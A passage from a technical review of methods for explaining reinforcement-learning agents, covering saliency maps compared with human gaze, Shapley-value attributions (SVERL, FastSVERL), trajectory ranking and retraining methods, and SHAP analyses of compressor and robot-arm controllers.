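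Agents get into situations that good players avoid, so there is often no human recording to compare them with. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict where a person would look on any frame, and used its predictions as the reference answer. On recordings the network had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze, which is high for this kind of task but still far from a perfect match.

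They made the agents' maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues and compared them with the predicted gaze in two ways. The correlation coefficient treats both kinds of mismatch alike: places that only the person looked at and places that only the agent depended on. The second measure is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with G for the gaze map and M for the agent's map:

KL = Σ G(x) ln [G(x) / M(x)]

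This measure mainly penalises an agent for missing something that people look at. Suppose people divide their gaze equally between the ball and the paddle. An agent whose map puts a quarter of its weight on each and the rest on the bricks gets a divergence of 0.69. An agent whose map puts 99% on the ball and 1% on the paddle gets 1.61. Guo and colleagues included the measure because people can keep track of things without looking at them, so an object that nobody looks at may still matter.

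### Likeness to human gaze during training

The main agents used PPO, with five training runs for each game and setting. Before training, the correlation between their saliency maps and human gaze was 0.170, since even a random network responds to conspicuous objects. After training it was 0.320, still far below the average correlation of 0.924 between the maps of separately trained agents.

Likeness to human gaze also rose with the score. Across ten points in training, its average correlation with the score was 0.813, compared with 0.404 for the correlation between the score and likeness to a map of moving objects. Guo and colleagues found a similar relationship among trained agents that used other algorithms. The correlation averaged 0.631 over five games, ranging from 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man to a statistically insignificant 0.298 in Frostbite.

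These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost anything that improves steadily during training will correlate with the score, and ten stages of the same training are not independent policies. The result also depends on the data. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with frames and eye positions recorded from human play, the relationship held in most games, but in Frostbite one of their two measures had a statistically insignificant correlation of −0.46 with the score.

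In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult game of ladders, enemies and keys, the agents' maps became more human-like during training although the agents never scored. Maps can therefore become more human-like without the agent showing any skill. *CR-Eyes* (2026), which models how players sample the screen with their eyes, describes a similar case, in which an agent identified its own character as the relevant object but still didn't play effectively.

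To compare algorithms, the researchers also cut the score display out of the images. This is fair to agents that estimate action values, whose maps often highlight the score, but it would hide a shortcut like the Amidar agent's.

### Discount factors and failures

Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor, γ. On average, the maps were most human-like at γ = 0.9, where a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. At the usual 0.99, it counts for about 90%. Agents trained with 0.9 scored 15% higher in Seaquest and 18% higher in Ms. Pac-Man than those trained with 0.99.

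In Seaquest, the maps of the more far-sighted agents highlighted the oxygen bar, while people mostly looked at approaching enemies. People know the submarine needs oxygen, but they only need to glance at the bar now and then because they remember roughly how much is left. An expert who used gaze as the reference answer would therefore be wrong to count the oxygen bar as a mistake, even though these agents did play worse.

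The most direct test of whether gaze can help find errors used 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. Guo and colleagues left out Freeway because its agent played almost perfectly. They reasoned that if the maps were less human-like than usual on these frames, the agent had probably missed something important. If the maps were more human-like, the agent had probably detected the danger but chosen the wrong action.

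In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's map became less similar to the predicted human gaze before a failure, and in one example it did not highlight an enemy that the predicted gaze did. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the similarity rose before a failure, so a reviewer who favored human-like maps would have rated these two agents highest shortly before they died. One Ms. Pac-Man map highlighted both Pac-Man and the ghost about to catch it, as a person's gaze would, but the agent still ran into the ghost.

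The distinction between bad perception and bad decisions is a useful hypothesis, but comparing saliency with human gaze doesn't establish it. Frames just before a death often have an enemy next to the player, and this alone could draw human gaze and the agent's saliency to the same spot. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using differences from human gaze to form hypotheses, then changing the game to test them.

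### Why likeness does not certify a policy

An agent's saliency maps probably become more like human gaze as its skill improves because any competent policy has to respond to some of the same objects. A Breakout agent that ignores the ball will lose, so training makes the ball more salient in both sound and flawed policies. Beyond that, the policies often differ in how they use the objects. In Pong, for example, some agents followed their opponent's paddle, and comparing their saliency maps with human gaze probably would not have exposed this flaw.

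The correlation also mostly reflects the difference between beginners and skilled agents, which the score already shows. An expert deciding whether to approve a policy needs to distinguish between agents that all score well, and a trend across the whole of training may help little with that.

Beylier and colleagues' 2025 work on attention trajectories builds on the gaze study but uses no human reference. It compares agents with similar scores. An attention trajectory tracks each object's share of the saliency during training. In Breakout, attention shifted in much the same way at first under all four algorithms, from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN later shifted back to the bricks, which made them vulnerable when the bricks changed colour. A single comparison with human gaze early in training would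 have missed this later shift.

They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents' saliency stayed partly on this ball, which suggested wasted effort, and the agents' behaviour confirmed it. In 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls, the agents mostly went for the rewarded one but sometimes chased the other, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

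In another experiment, a simulated human arm had to press one of four buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied heavily on the arm's sense of its own position, while agents trained with moving buttons had significantly more saliency on the buttons. Beylier and colleagues take this as a sign that the first group had overfitted to the fixed layout. The evidence is suggestive, but the second group also performed far worse (an average score of −4.5, compared with 76.4), so the groups differed in more than what they relied on. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would test for overfitting more directly.

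Trajectories also depend on a list of objects that the researchers choose in advance, and Beylier and colleagues note that the list may hide relations such as distances and speeds. The Pong shortcut relied on such a relation, so a trajectory alone would not have revealed it.

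## Explaining one action or the whole return

In Seaquest, the oxygen bar usually matters little for the next move but a great deal for the rest of the game. Most attributions explain a single action or value estimate, so they can mislead an expert who is thinking about the action's consequences.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) points out that earlier Shapley attributions for agents left out how an agent's observations affect its performance. Its framework is called SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out a fuller version that explains three things: behaviour (what the agent does), outcome (the return it gets) and prediction (the return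 that the agent or an observer expects).

All three use the ordinary Shapley formula. They differ in the characteristic function, which gives the quantity being shared out when only some features are visible. Let s be the state to explain, C the visible features and s_C their values. For behaviour, the function is the probability of an action a:

π_C(a) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) × π(s′, a)

Here π(s′, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s′. The weight p(s′ | s_C) is the share of time the agent spends in s′, counting only states that match the visible features. Hiding a feature therefore means averaging π(s′, a) over all the states that look the same without it.

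For outcome, the function is an expected return:

v_C = expected return from s, if the agent follows π_C whenever it is in s and π everywhere else

Hiding a feature now means that the agent must act without it in this one state. The environment stays the same, and the agent sees all features again from the next state onward.

For prediction, the function averages the estimated return v̂, such as a critic's output:

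v̂_C = Σ p(s′ | s_C) × v̂(s′)

In this case only the forecaster lacks the feature. The agent still sees it and acts as usual.

Suppose a light signals left and an agent follows it, but the agent goes left or right with equal probability when the light is hidden. Because the light is the only feature, its attribution is the difference between the result with the light visible and the result with it hidden. For the probability of going left, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, regardless of the rewards. The outcome attribution is the difference in expected reward. If both routes give a reward of 10, it is 10 − 10 = 0. If left gives 10 and right gives 2, the agent would average 6 without the light, so the outcome attribution is 10 − 6 = 4.

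The prediction attribution also depends on what happens at other times. Suppose the light points left half the time and right the other half, and the agent always follows it. The table gives the attributions at a moment when the light points left.

| What the routes pay | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always pay 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The route the light points to pays 10, the other 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
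| Both pay 10 when the light points left, and 2 when it points right | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |

In the middle row, the agent always earns 10, so a forecaster learns nothing from the light, but the agent would do worse without it. In the last row, the light helps the forecaster but not the agent.

### A grid with three right answers

In one of Beechey and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent starts in one of two neighbouring squares. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +10. From the right-hand square, the goal is three moves north. From the left-hand square, which they call state 1, the way north is blocked, so the agent must first go east. The features are the agent's x- and y-coordinates.

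The agent spends a seventh of its moves in state 1, where it goes east, and it goes north in every other state it visits. If both coordinates are hidden in state 1, it goes east there with probability 1/7. Each failed attempt to go north reduces the return by 1 and leaves the agent where it was. If it goes east with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so its return is 7 − 1/p. With both coordinates hidden, the return is 0. Knowing y narrows the possibilities to the two starting squares, which raises p to 1/3 and the return to 4. Knowing x raises p to 1 and the return to 6.

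Beechey and colleagues work through the outcome for this state. The same layout also determines the other two columns:

| Visible in state 1 | Probability of east | Return achieved | Return forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y only | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Shapley value of x** | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| **Shapley value of y** | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

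The x coordinate counts eight times as much as the y coordinate for the action but twice as much for the outcome, because even a vague idea of the location saves the agent several wasted moves. In the forecast, both values are negative because the coordinates show that the agent is at the square farthest from the goal.

A specialist asked which coordinate is relevant here could give three different answers. One thinking about the next move would name x and hardly mention y. One thinking about the consequences would name both, and one thinking about the forecast would say that both lower it. Each answer is correct for one column, but comparing it with another could produce a false alarm or false reassurance. An expert check therefore has to specify what is being explained before anyone marks a feature.

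In one of the paper's noughts-and-crosses positions, the agent must block its opponent's line or lose. The outcome attribution is highest for the opponent's two marks, as any player would expect. The prediction attribution is zero for every square, because both sides play perfectly from every position and the forecast is always a draw. An expert who mistook these zeros for an explanation of the move would conclude that the agent had missed the threat. Experts could make this mistake because some earlier researchers ran SHAP on an agent's value estimates and others ran it on its policy.

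The sign of an attribution can also mislead. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the clue from the agent's first guess leaves two possible codes. The clue helps the agent choose a good second guess, so the clue's behaviour and outcome attributions are positive. Its prediction attribution is strongly negative because a different clue would have left only one code. An expert who reads negative as "harmful to the agent" would wrongly conclude that the clue hurt the agent.

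Outcome attributions count consequences until the end of the episode, but they hide the feature in only one state. In 2023 Beechey and colleagues also defined a global version that hides it in every state. In a grid of the same kind, this version gave 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. Neither version estimates how much a sensor matters when an engineer can retrain the agent without it, because the agent with missing features only imitates its old policy.

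Averaging single-state explanations doesn't summarise the policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that behaviour and prediction attributions always average to zero over the states the agent visits, because they measure departures from the average behaviour or prediction over those states.

### When two features carry the same information

Because of how SVERL hides features, it can fail to show whether a policy relies on a shortcut. The delivery cart's warning lamp lights up exactly when its battery is low. If the battery is low half the time, the cart charges with probability 0.5 when both features are hidden. Knowing either feature raises this to 1 when the battery is low, so the lamp and the gauge each get a share of 0.25. These shares are the same whether the policy uses the lamp, the gauge or both.

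Beechey and colleagues show the same effect with two cars that follow road signs. One uses only the arrow on the sign, and the other uses both the arrow and the distance. If the calculation uses what each car would actually do with part of the sign covered, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance 0 for the first car, while each gets 0.25 for the second. But SVERL's standard definition gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each for both cars, because either one is enough to identify the junction on this route.

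Another method fills in hidden features at random, regardless of the visible ones. If the policy uses only the lamp, the lamp then gets 0.5 and the gauge gets 0. This requires running the policy on a full battery and a lit lamp, a combination it has never encountered. Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid this because they consider a policy's response to an undefined state uninterpretable. They add that neural networks tend to use every feature to some degree, so an exact zero would be rare.

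Their choice makes sense for describing what information goes with an action. To find a shortcut, though, we need the unfamiliar combination, which shows what happens when the lamp does not match the battery. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated, so the standard definition would split the credit nearly equally between them for both a sound agent and a flawed one.

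### Agreement with intuition

In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues claim that SVERL's explanations "match and supplement human intuition". They relied only on their own intuition, reasoning about small problems and comparing the results with what they expected.

Some of these comparisons are informative. In a grid where north is always the best move, hiding the coordinates cannot change what the agent does, so their contribution to its performance should be zero. The outcome attributions are zero, but the older method, which attributes the action value, gives the y-coordinate −0.5 in one of the starting squares. This is a good argument that the older method measures something other than contribution to performance. In Minesweeper, any player can verify from the numbers on the board that only one opened square reveals where the second mine is, and that square gets by far the highest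 outcome attribution.

The broader claim is harder to test. In several grids, the "intuitive" analysis begins by asking what the agent would do if it knew only x or only y, which is already most of the calculation. When a result was unexpected, they looked for a reason and counted the result as adding to intuition. In a taxi game, for example, knowing the destination made the agent do worse before it had picked up its passenger, and they explained that this knowledge could lead it to drive there too early. That explanation is probably right, but if unexpected results are counted as adding to intuition and the rest as matching it, no result could count against the method.

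The 2023 paper reported that the y-coordinate in the taxi game contributed much more than the x-coordinate, and gave a plausible reason: a taxi that knows only x may try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place and receive a penalty. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two contributions, and that x contributes more. They say the original discussion was not entirely wrong but considered only some combinations of features. Still, people who understood both the method and the game had found a convincing reason for a mislabelled result, and a domain expert could easily do the same.

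Beechey and colleagues acknowledge the danger of reading too much into attributions. In Minesweeper, the two squares that hid mines had negative outcome attributions, and the researchers suspected that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They checked the behaviour attributions, which were positive, as expected. One move earlier, however, one of these squares had no negative outcome attribution, because seeing it unopened raised the probability of the best move even more than that of opening the square. They leave user studies to future work.

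### The cost of exact values

An exact explanation requires a calculation for every subset of features in every state, so the number of calculations grows as 2ⁿ times the number of states, where n is the number of features. The small Minesweeper board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so it requires roughly 11 billion calculations. Beechey and colleagues describe this as the limit of what is feasible.

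Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the calculation with neural networks in a method called FastSVERL. One network takes states with some features hidden and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Because the hidden values are missing from its input, its best prediction is the average over matching states, which is the behaviour function. Another network learns to output the Shapley values directly, and a final correction makes them add up to the right total. Explaining outcomes takes a further network, which estimates the return when some features of the chosen state are hidden from the agent.

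On a Mastermind game with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each component tested. That still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1, which could matter when a change in probability of at most 1 is divided among eight features. Errors in the earlier networks also carried over into the later ones. A variant that skips the first network by sampling one matching state at a time halved the training time for behaviour explanations and was about as accurate as training with exact values.

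Beechey and Şimşek then tested larger games, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training stabilized after about as many updates as in games with 24 features, but nobody can compute the exact values at this size. The training error shows only that the second network fits the first. Their evidence that the explanations make sense is a single board, where the guesses needed to deduce the code got high scores and the unused rows got scores near zero. This example is plausible, but it is not an independent check, which would be most useful in games this large.

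An approximation can also describe an outdated version of the policy. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent, errors jumped as the agent improved quickly. Updating the networks at least ten times for each update to the agent kept the errors fairly low.

### Ranking whole trajectories

Other methods explain a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank trajectories by the importance of their states. A common measure of importance is the gap between the best and worst action values:

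ΔQ(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For the cart, the gap is 47.4 − 4 = 43.4 on a low battery, where a wrong choice strands it, and only 5.3 on a full one, where charging wastes a step. The measure depends on the worst available action, even if no sensible agent would take it. Clifford F and colleagues multiply the gap by a second term and average the product over the trajectory. In their preferred version, the second term is the state's estimated value relative to that of the final state.

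Clifford F and colleagues tested this on runs collected throughout training, both good and bad. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, the five top-ranked runs had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The runs ranked highest by ΔQ alone had an average reward of 117 and lasted the full 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum, the two rankings barely differed (68.8 steps against 70). The researchers chose their second term after comparing several on these same tasks, so the LunarLander gap may be smaller on other tasks.

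One method explains why an agent took a path by going back to each state on it, forcing a different action and letting the policy continue. In LunarLander, every such detour from the method's chosen run earned less than the run itself, while some detours from the run chosen by ΔQ earned more. An expert could check these comparisons by replaying them in the simulator, and could also ask for a detour that a pilot would have considered.

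However, detours that perform worse are weak evidence that the policy is sound. The procedure first picks the best-performing run among the top-ranked ones, so it tends to select runs that are hard to improve. The detours also take place in the ordinary environment with the ordinary reward. A Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle could easily pass this test, because it would often lose a point if it moved away from the paddle's level.

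A single forced action may also make too little difference to be worth showing. Amitai, Septon and Amir report in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) that when they chose states by differences in Q-values, their agents returned to their original path almost immediately, leaving two nearly identical trajectories. They note that this depends on the domain, and some mistakes can't be undone. The agent an expert has to approve is usually fully trained, and Clifford F and colleagues say that their ranking is less informative for such an agent because nearly all its runs are of similar quality.

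### Removing a behaviour and retraining

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, look for the behaviours that produce a trade-off between goals. Their agents control simulated robots with two objectives, such as speed and saving energy, and a user sets the weight of each. TREX works in four steps:

1. Record 25 runs of the agent and cut them into overlapping pieces of 20 steps.
2. Group similar pieces into clusters, using the agent's own network to represent them.
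3. Train a copy of the agent on all the pieces, and another copy for each cluster with that cluster left out.
4. Compare the copies' returns on each objective.

With equal weights on a running robot called HalfCheetah, the full copy scored 1,781 for speed and 2,129 for saving energy. Without Cluster 0, the scores were 2,387 and 1,813. Without Cluster 2, they were 1,273 and 2,360. Videos showed small, slow hops in Cluster 0 and longer strides in Cluster 2, which fits the numbers. (The paper's discussion says that removing Cluster 0 saved energy and reduced speed, but its table and its description of the videos show the opposite.)

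Someone who knows how legged robots move could check this by watching the pieces, predicting which objective the robot would do worse on without them, and comparing the prediction with the retrained copy. Ideally, they would make the prediction before seeing the scores. Rajapakse and colleagues instead used the videos to confirm results they already had.

However, the results describe the copies, which can differ a lot from the agent. On a swimming robot with most of the weight on saving energy, the agent scored 51 on the other objective and the full copy scored 70. That 36% gap is larger than the largest effect of removing any cluster, which was 28%. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and how demanding it is to train a new copy for every cluster. They report only one score for each copy, so it's hard to tell how much the score would change if they trained the same copy again.

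The reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) gives some independent support to the idea behind TREX. It examined the earlier method that TREX adapts and found that leaving clusters out of the training data lowered the policy's estimated value, with larger drops for more important clusters. Knowing what an agent learned from can help repair a policy, but it doesn't establish which inputs drive the policy now.

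### Splitting the forecast by time step

A Q-value adds up all future rewards, so it hides when the agent expects them. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, change the network's output so that it predicts each of the next N rewards separately. The method works because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

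Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

They retrained existing Atari agents to produce this output with little effect on performance.

For the cart on a low battery, each of the two Q-values would become a sequence of expected rewards. A dispatcher could then see that the agent expects a full delivery after a one-step wait if it charges, and a late delivery followed by no more work if it doesn't. Researchers can also make a separate saliency map for each future reward. In Seaquest, such maps could distinguish an oxygen bar that matters for distant rewards from an enemy that matters for immediate ones.

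Forecasts like these are unusually easy to verify. If the agent predicts a reward two steps from now, an observer can wait two steps to check, and can measure over many runs how often the predictions come true. Experts can also judge whether the expected sequence makes sense for the task. But the method explains a prediction, and an agent that relies on a shortcut can still forecast its rewards perfectly, as the lamp-following cart would until the lamp failed. In an actor-critic, the actor also may not pursue what the critic values, as happened with the end wall in CoinRun.

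### Distant causes in language-model agents

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how well attribution methods find causes further back in a trajectory in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. Their agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and banking software. A trajectory here is a transcript whose components are instructions, replies, tool calls with their results, and stored notes. The benchmark contains 1,351 transcripts, each with a behaviour to explain and one earlier component labelled as its main cause. The behaviours are 409 actions that served the user's task, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals.

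They tried two simple methods. Leave-one-out removes a component and measures how much less likely the behaviour becomes. The incremental method reveals the transcript piece by piece and measures how much more likely each new component makes the behaviour. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first, split by whether that cause came directly before the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Leave-one-out, directly before | Leave-one-out, further back | Incremental, directly before | Incremental, further back |
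|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served the task | 100% | 12.0% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Unsafe action | 85.2% | 36.8% | 41.3% | 30.1% |
| Refusal | 94.6% | 44.6% | 18.0% | 12.7% |

Both methods did worse on distant causes for every kind of behaviour. One likely reason is that later components repeat or act on the original instruction, so removing the instruction alone changes little, just as a square guarded by two rooks is still guarded when one is removed.

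The columns also differ in transcript length. The perfect scores come from 117 very short transcripts, in which usually only a system message and the user's request came before the action. Longer transcripts contain more wrong answers to choose from. A method that always picked the latest component would also score 100% on adjacent causes and 0% on the rest, so a preference for recent text could produce much of the pattern. Causes "further back" were usually still close to the action, at an average distance of 2.4 to 3.9 components, depending on the source and behaviour, though the longest distance was 23.

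The labels are also uncertain. Language models helped write them. The paper's introduction mentions human review, but its description of the procedure mentions only automatic checks and a language-model reviewer. Chen, Sun and colleagues accept that some transcripts have other plausible explanations. When leave-one-out results differ from a label, the method may be wrong, or the labelled component may have had little effect on the agent.

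For control policies, the main lesson of the benchmark is that a method that works on immediate causes may not work on distant ones. A language-model agent can reread an old instruction because it is still in the transcript. Many control policies receive only the current state, so an earlier event can affect them only by changing that state, for example by draining a battery. The benchmark also traces a behaviour back to its cause and does not measure return, whereas an outcome attribution links a state to its later consequences. Its percentages are therefore not error rates for explanations of a robot or a treatment policy. They are more relevant to control policies with a long memory, which can also act on something no longer in view.

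## Physical control: compressors, a robot lever and air traffic

People who judge an agent that runs a machine can rely partly on physics. When a factory draws more compressed air and the tank pressure falls, the compressors have to work harder, regardless of any engineer's opinion. Physics is a more reliable reference than a chess player's marks or a gamer's gaze, but it is enough to answer only some of the questions an explanation raises.

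### A controller for compressed air

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained an agent to run the compressors of a tool factory. The plant has three 30-kilowatt compressors, two with variable speed and one that either runs at a fixed speed or is off. The agent's inputs are the tank pressure, the demand for air over the next few five-second steps, and each compressor's current level. The reward penalizes electricity costs, pressure above a reference value, and switching the fixed-speed compressor too often. They trained the agent in a simulator based on measurements from the factory. On one recorded day, it kept the pressure lower than the installed controller had and used about 4% less energy.

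They then examined the policy in three ways. First, in perturbation tests, they held the pressure at one of five values, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, and plotted the agent's output. Output rose smoothly with one compressor but in jumps with three, much as it does when a plant starts its machines one after another. Next, they averaged the size of the gradient for each input over 800 random states, and pressure had the highest average in all four setups. Finally, they used SHAP to estimate Shapley values for 120 states. Pressure ranked first again, usually followed by the first forecast value. Low pressure and high forecasts pushed the output up, and the opposite values pushed it down.

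Bezold and colleagues call the policy "physically plausible" on these grounds. The directions are the strongest evidence, because physics determines which are correct. A program could check them using the metamorphic relation that lowering only the pressure should not reduce the total output. However, four of the five pressures in the perturbation tests were at or above the system's limit of 8 bar, so those tests cover little of normal operation.

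Physics gives less guidance on how the inputs should rank. Bezold and colleagues explain the low scores of the compressor levels by noting that separate controllers carry out the agent's settings, so the agent needs little information about what the machines are doing. An engineer could equally argue that the agent does need this information. The reward penalises frequent switching, so a good agent should take into account whether the fixed-speed compressor is already running.

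The researchers added up the SHAP values over all the compressors, which may also have hidden some of the compressor levels' influence. Suppose the input showing that compressor 1 is running raises the agent's setting for compressor 1 by 0.4 and lowers its setting for compressor 2 by 0.4. The two contributions cancel, so the input scores zero even though it changed the decision.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. In an analysis of nine typical situations, the highest pressure made a large negative contribution. In another, the researchers varied the pressure in a wave, and its contribution stayed positive throughout. They judged both results plausible. Both could be right if the wave stayed below the average pressure, but few explanations would fail a check that accepts either sign.

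A high SHAP score for the demand forecast could falsely reassure engineers, who would probably approve of it because planning ahead saves energy. The agent seems to have received the demand that actually followed, so its forecasts were never wrong. A policy that relies on perfect forecasts could let the pressure drop when a real forecast is too low, and the SHAP plots would look the same. Giving the agent wrong forecasts would test for this weakness, but Bezold and colleagues leave forecast uncertainty to future work.

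### An agent stopped after five iterations

In the setup with three compressors and three forecast steps, Bezold and colleagues ran SHAP on one policy that was certainly bad, because they had stopped its training after five iterations. The level of compressor 1 ranked highest, above both the pressure and the first forecast value. An engineer would probably have objected to that ranking, so in this case the explanation looked wrong and the policy was flawed.

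This is weak evidence that SHAP can detect errors, because the researchers already knew that the agent had barely trained and could have seen this from its reward. A more useful test would compare two agents that earn similar rewards, one of which has a hidden flaw. In this setup, only the rank of the pressure clearly distinguished the fully trained agent from the barely trained one. SHAP ranked compressor level 1 above its first forecast value for both agents, although the gradients for the fully trained agent ranked them the other way round.

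Bezold and colleagues conclude that attributions are informative only when the policy already performs reasonably well, and say that SHAP "incorrectly" identified the compressor level as most relevant. But SHAP describes the policy it is given, and a barely trained network may respond most to that input, so the ranking could be faithful even if the policy is bad. If engineers trusted attributions only for policies they already knew to be good, they could not use them to find out whether a policy was good.

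### A robot arm and a lever

An explanation of a robot arm's policy clashed with intuition, although the policy mostly worked. In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) trained a small arm to move a lever to a chosen angle. The agent had 20 inputs, including the arm's joint angles and velocities, the distance from the gripper to the lever's base, and the lever's current and desired angles. It controlled three joints and the gripper. After training in two simulators, it ran five episodes on a real arm.

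SHAP gave the most importance to the lever's current and desired angles, which makes sense because the task is impossible without them. The distances to the lever also scored fairly high. The joint angles contributed surprisingly little, even though three of the four actions move those joints. Remman and Lekkas suspected that SHAP was at fault, because it treats inputs as independent and an arm's joint angles and gripper position clearly are not. The joint angles may also have been of little use to the policy, because its actions are relative movements, such as "bend the elbow a little more", and the distance to the lever may often be enough to choose one.

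Remman and Lekkas explained only the first of the five episodes. In the second, the arm pushed the lever too far and then grasped its base by mistake, probably because the simulators modelled the real lever's friction and dimensions poorly. Explaining that episode would have shown whether SHAP could help diagnose a failure. They found it difficult to interpret the plots in a way that raised or lowered their trust in the agent.

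### Direct and indirect effects

The follow-up, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021), compared ordinary SHAP with causal SHAP, which also credits an input for its influence on other inputs.

In a simple example, a trolley rolls away from a mark for one second, and a controller then brakes it with one unit of force for every metre it has travelled. The controller doesn't use the trolley's velocity, so changing the velocity reading alone has no effect on the braking. Velocity affects the braking only indirectly, because a faster trolley travels further and the controller then brakes it harder.

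Suppose the trolley usually rolls at 2 metres per second and travels 2 metres, but this time it rolls at 5 metres per second and travels 5 metres. The braking force is 5 instead of 2, and SHAP divides the extra 3 units between the two inputs. Ordinary SHAP gives all 3 to position. Causal SHAP requires someone to specify which input influences which. If velocity influences position, setting the velocity to 5 also sets the position to 5. Velocity then adds 3 units if it is set before position and nothing if it is set after, so its average contribution is 1.5.

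| Method | Velocity's share | Position's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0 | 3 |
| Causal SHAP, velocity influences position | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Causal SHAP, position influences velocity | 0 | 3 |

The controller is the same in every row. The share that the method assigns to an input the controller never uses changes from 0 to 1.5 because a person entered different information about the trolley.

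For the lever task, the researchers trained an agent with only eight inputs. They specified that influence runs from the desired lever angle to the joint angles, then to the gripper's opening and its distance from the lever, and finally to the lever's current angle. They compared causal SHAP with ordinary SHAP at three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. Causal SHAP generally assigned more importance to the joint angles, and ordinary SHAP assigned more to the two distances. During the pull, those distances made up more than half of ordinary SHAP's total for three of the four actions.

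Remman and colleagues attribute the joint angles' gain to their place in the order. They also argue that these angles should score high, because a controller can hardly move joints without data on their positions, and conclude that domain knowledge can make explanations agree better with intuition. This reasoning is circular, because the researchers built in the assumption that the joints influence other inputs, which gave the joints more credit, and then counted the extra credit in the method's favour. The agreement mostly reflects that assumption and is little evidence about the policy.

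The order has a physical basis, since joint angles determine where the gripper is. Causal SHAP can therefore reasonably describe how the arm's posture leads to an action, but it is less suitable for identifying which readings the policy uses. Parts of the order were doubtful, because the software required the researchers to specify that the joint angles influence how far the gripper is open, which they say is not necessarily true.

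Causal SHAP also introduced a counterintuitive result. It scored the lever's current angle lowest overall at the moment of grasping, although the arm has to know where the lever is to grasp it. Remman and colleagues called this "curious" and attributed it to the angle coming last in the order. Freezing the joint readings and testing whether the arm could still move the lever would provide a check that does not depend on the order.

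### Does a high SHAP score predict a loss of return?

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, ran that kind of check on six simulated tasks. One was landing a spacecraft, and the others were making robots of different shapes move forward quickly. They measured each input's importance by averaging the size of its SHAP values over 1,000 states and all the agent's actions, after scaling the actions to make them comparable. They then replaced one input at a time with its average value and ran the agent for 100 episodes. If the importance scores are reliable, hiding a higher-scoring input should lower the return more, so the correlation between importance and return should be close to −1.

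| Task | Number of inputs | Correlation between importance and return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (a snake-like robot) | 8 | −0.91 |
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant (four legs) | 27 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | −0.04 |

SHAP scores correlated well with return in the two simplest tasks, although each of those correlations rests on only eight inputs. The scores accounted for about 31% of the variation in return for Ant and almost none for Hopper. Hiding any one of Hopper's inputs led to a similar collapse in return, whether its score was high or low.

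Engelhardt and colleagues watched episodes in which hiding a low-scoring input had done great damage, and saw robots fall over or enter a state that ended the episode. The SHAP score measures how much an input changes the actions on average, so an input that makes only small corrections can score low and still keep a one-legged robot upright. An expert who looked only at the highest-scoring inputs would overlook it. The low-scoring compressor levels in the factory could matter in the same way, and Bezold and colleagues accept that a low score doesn't prove an input is unimportant.

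Poor approximation probably didn't cause the mismatch. Engelhardt and colleagues used 1,000 background states to stand in for missing inputs, and their accuracy tests suggested that as few as five would be enough. They used SHAP to explain actions and then compared the scores with the return, so the mismatch doesn't make SHAP unfaithful. They leave SHAP values for the return to future work, though Beechey and colleagues' outcome attributions are similar.

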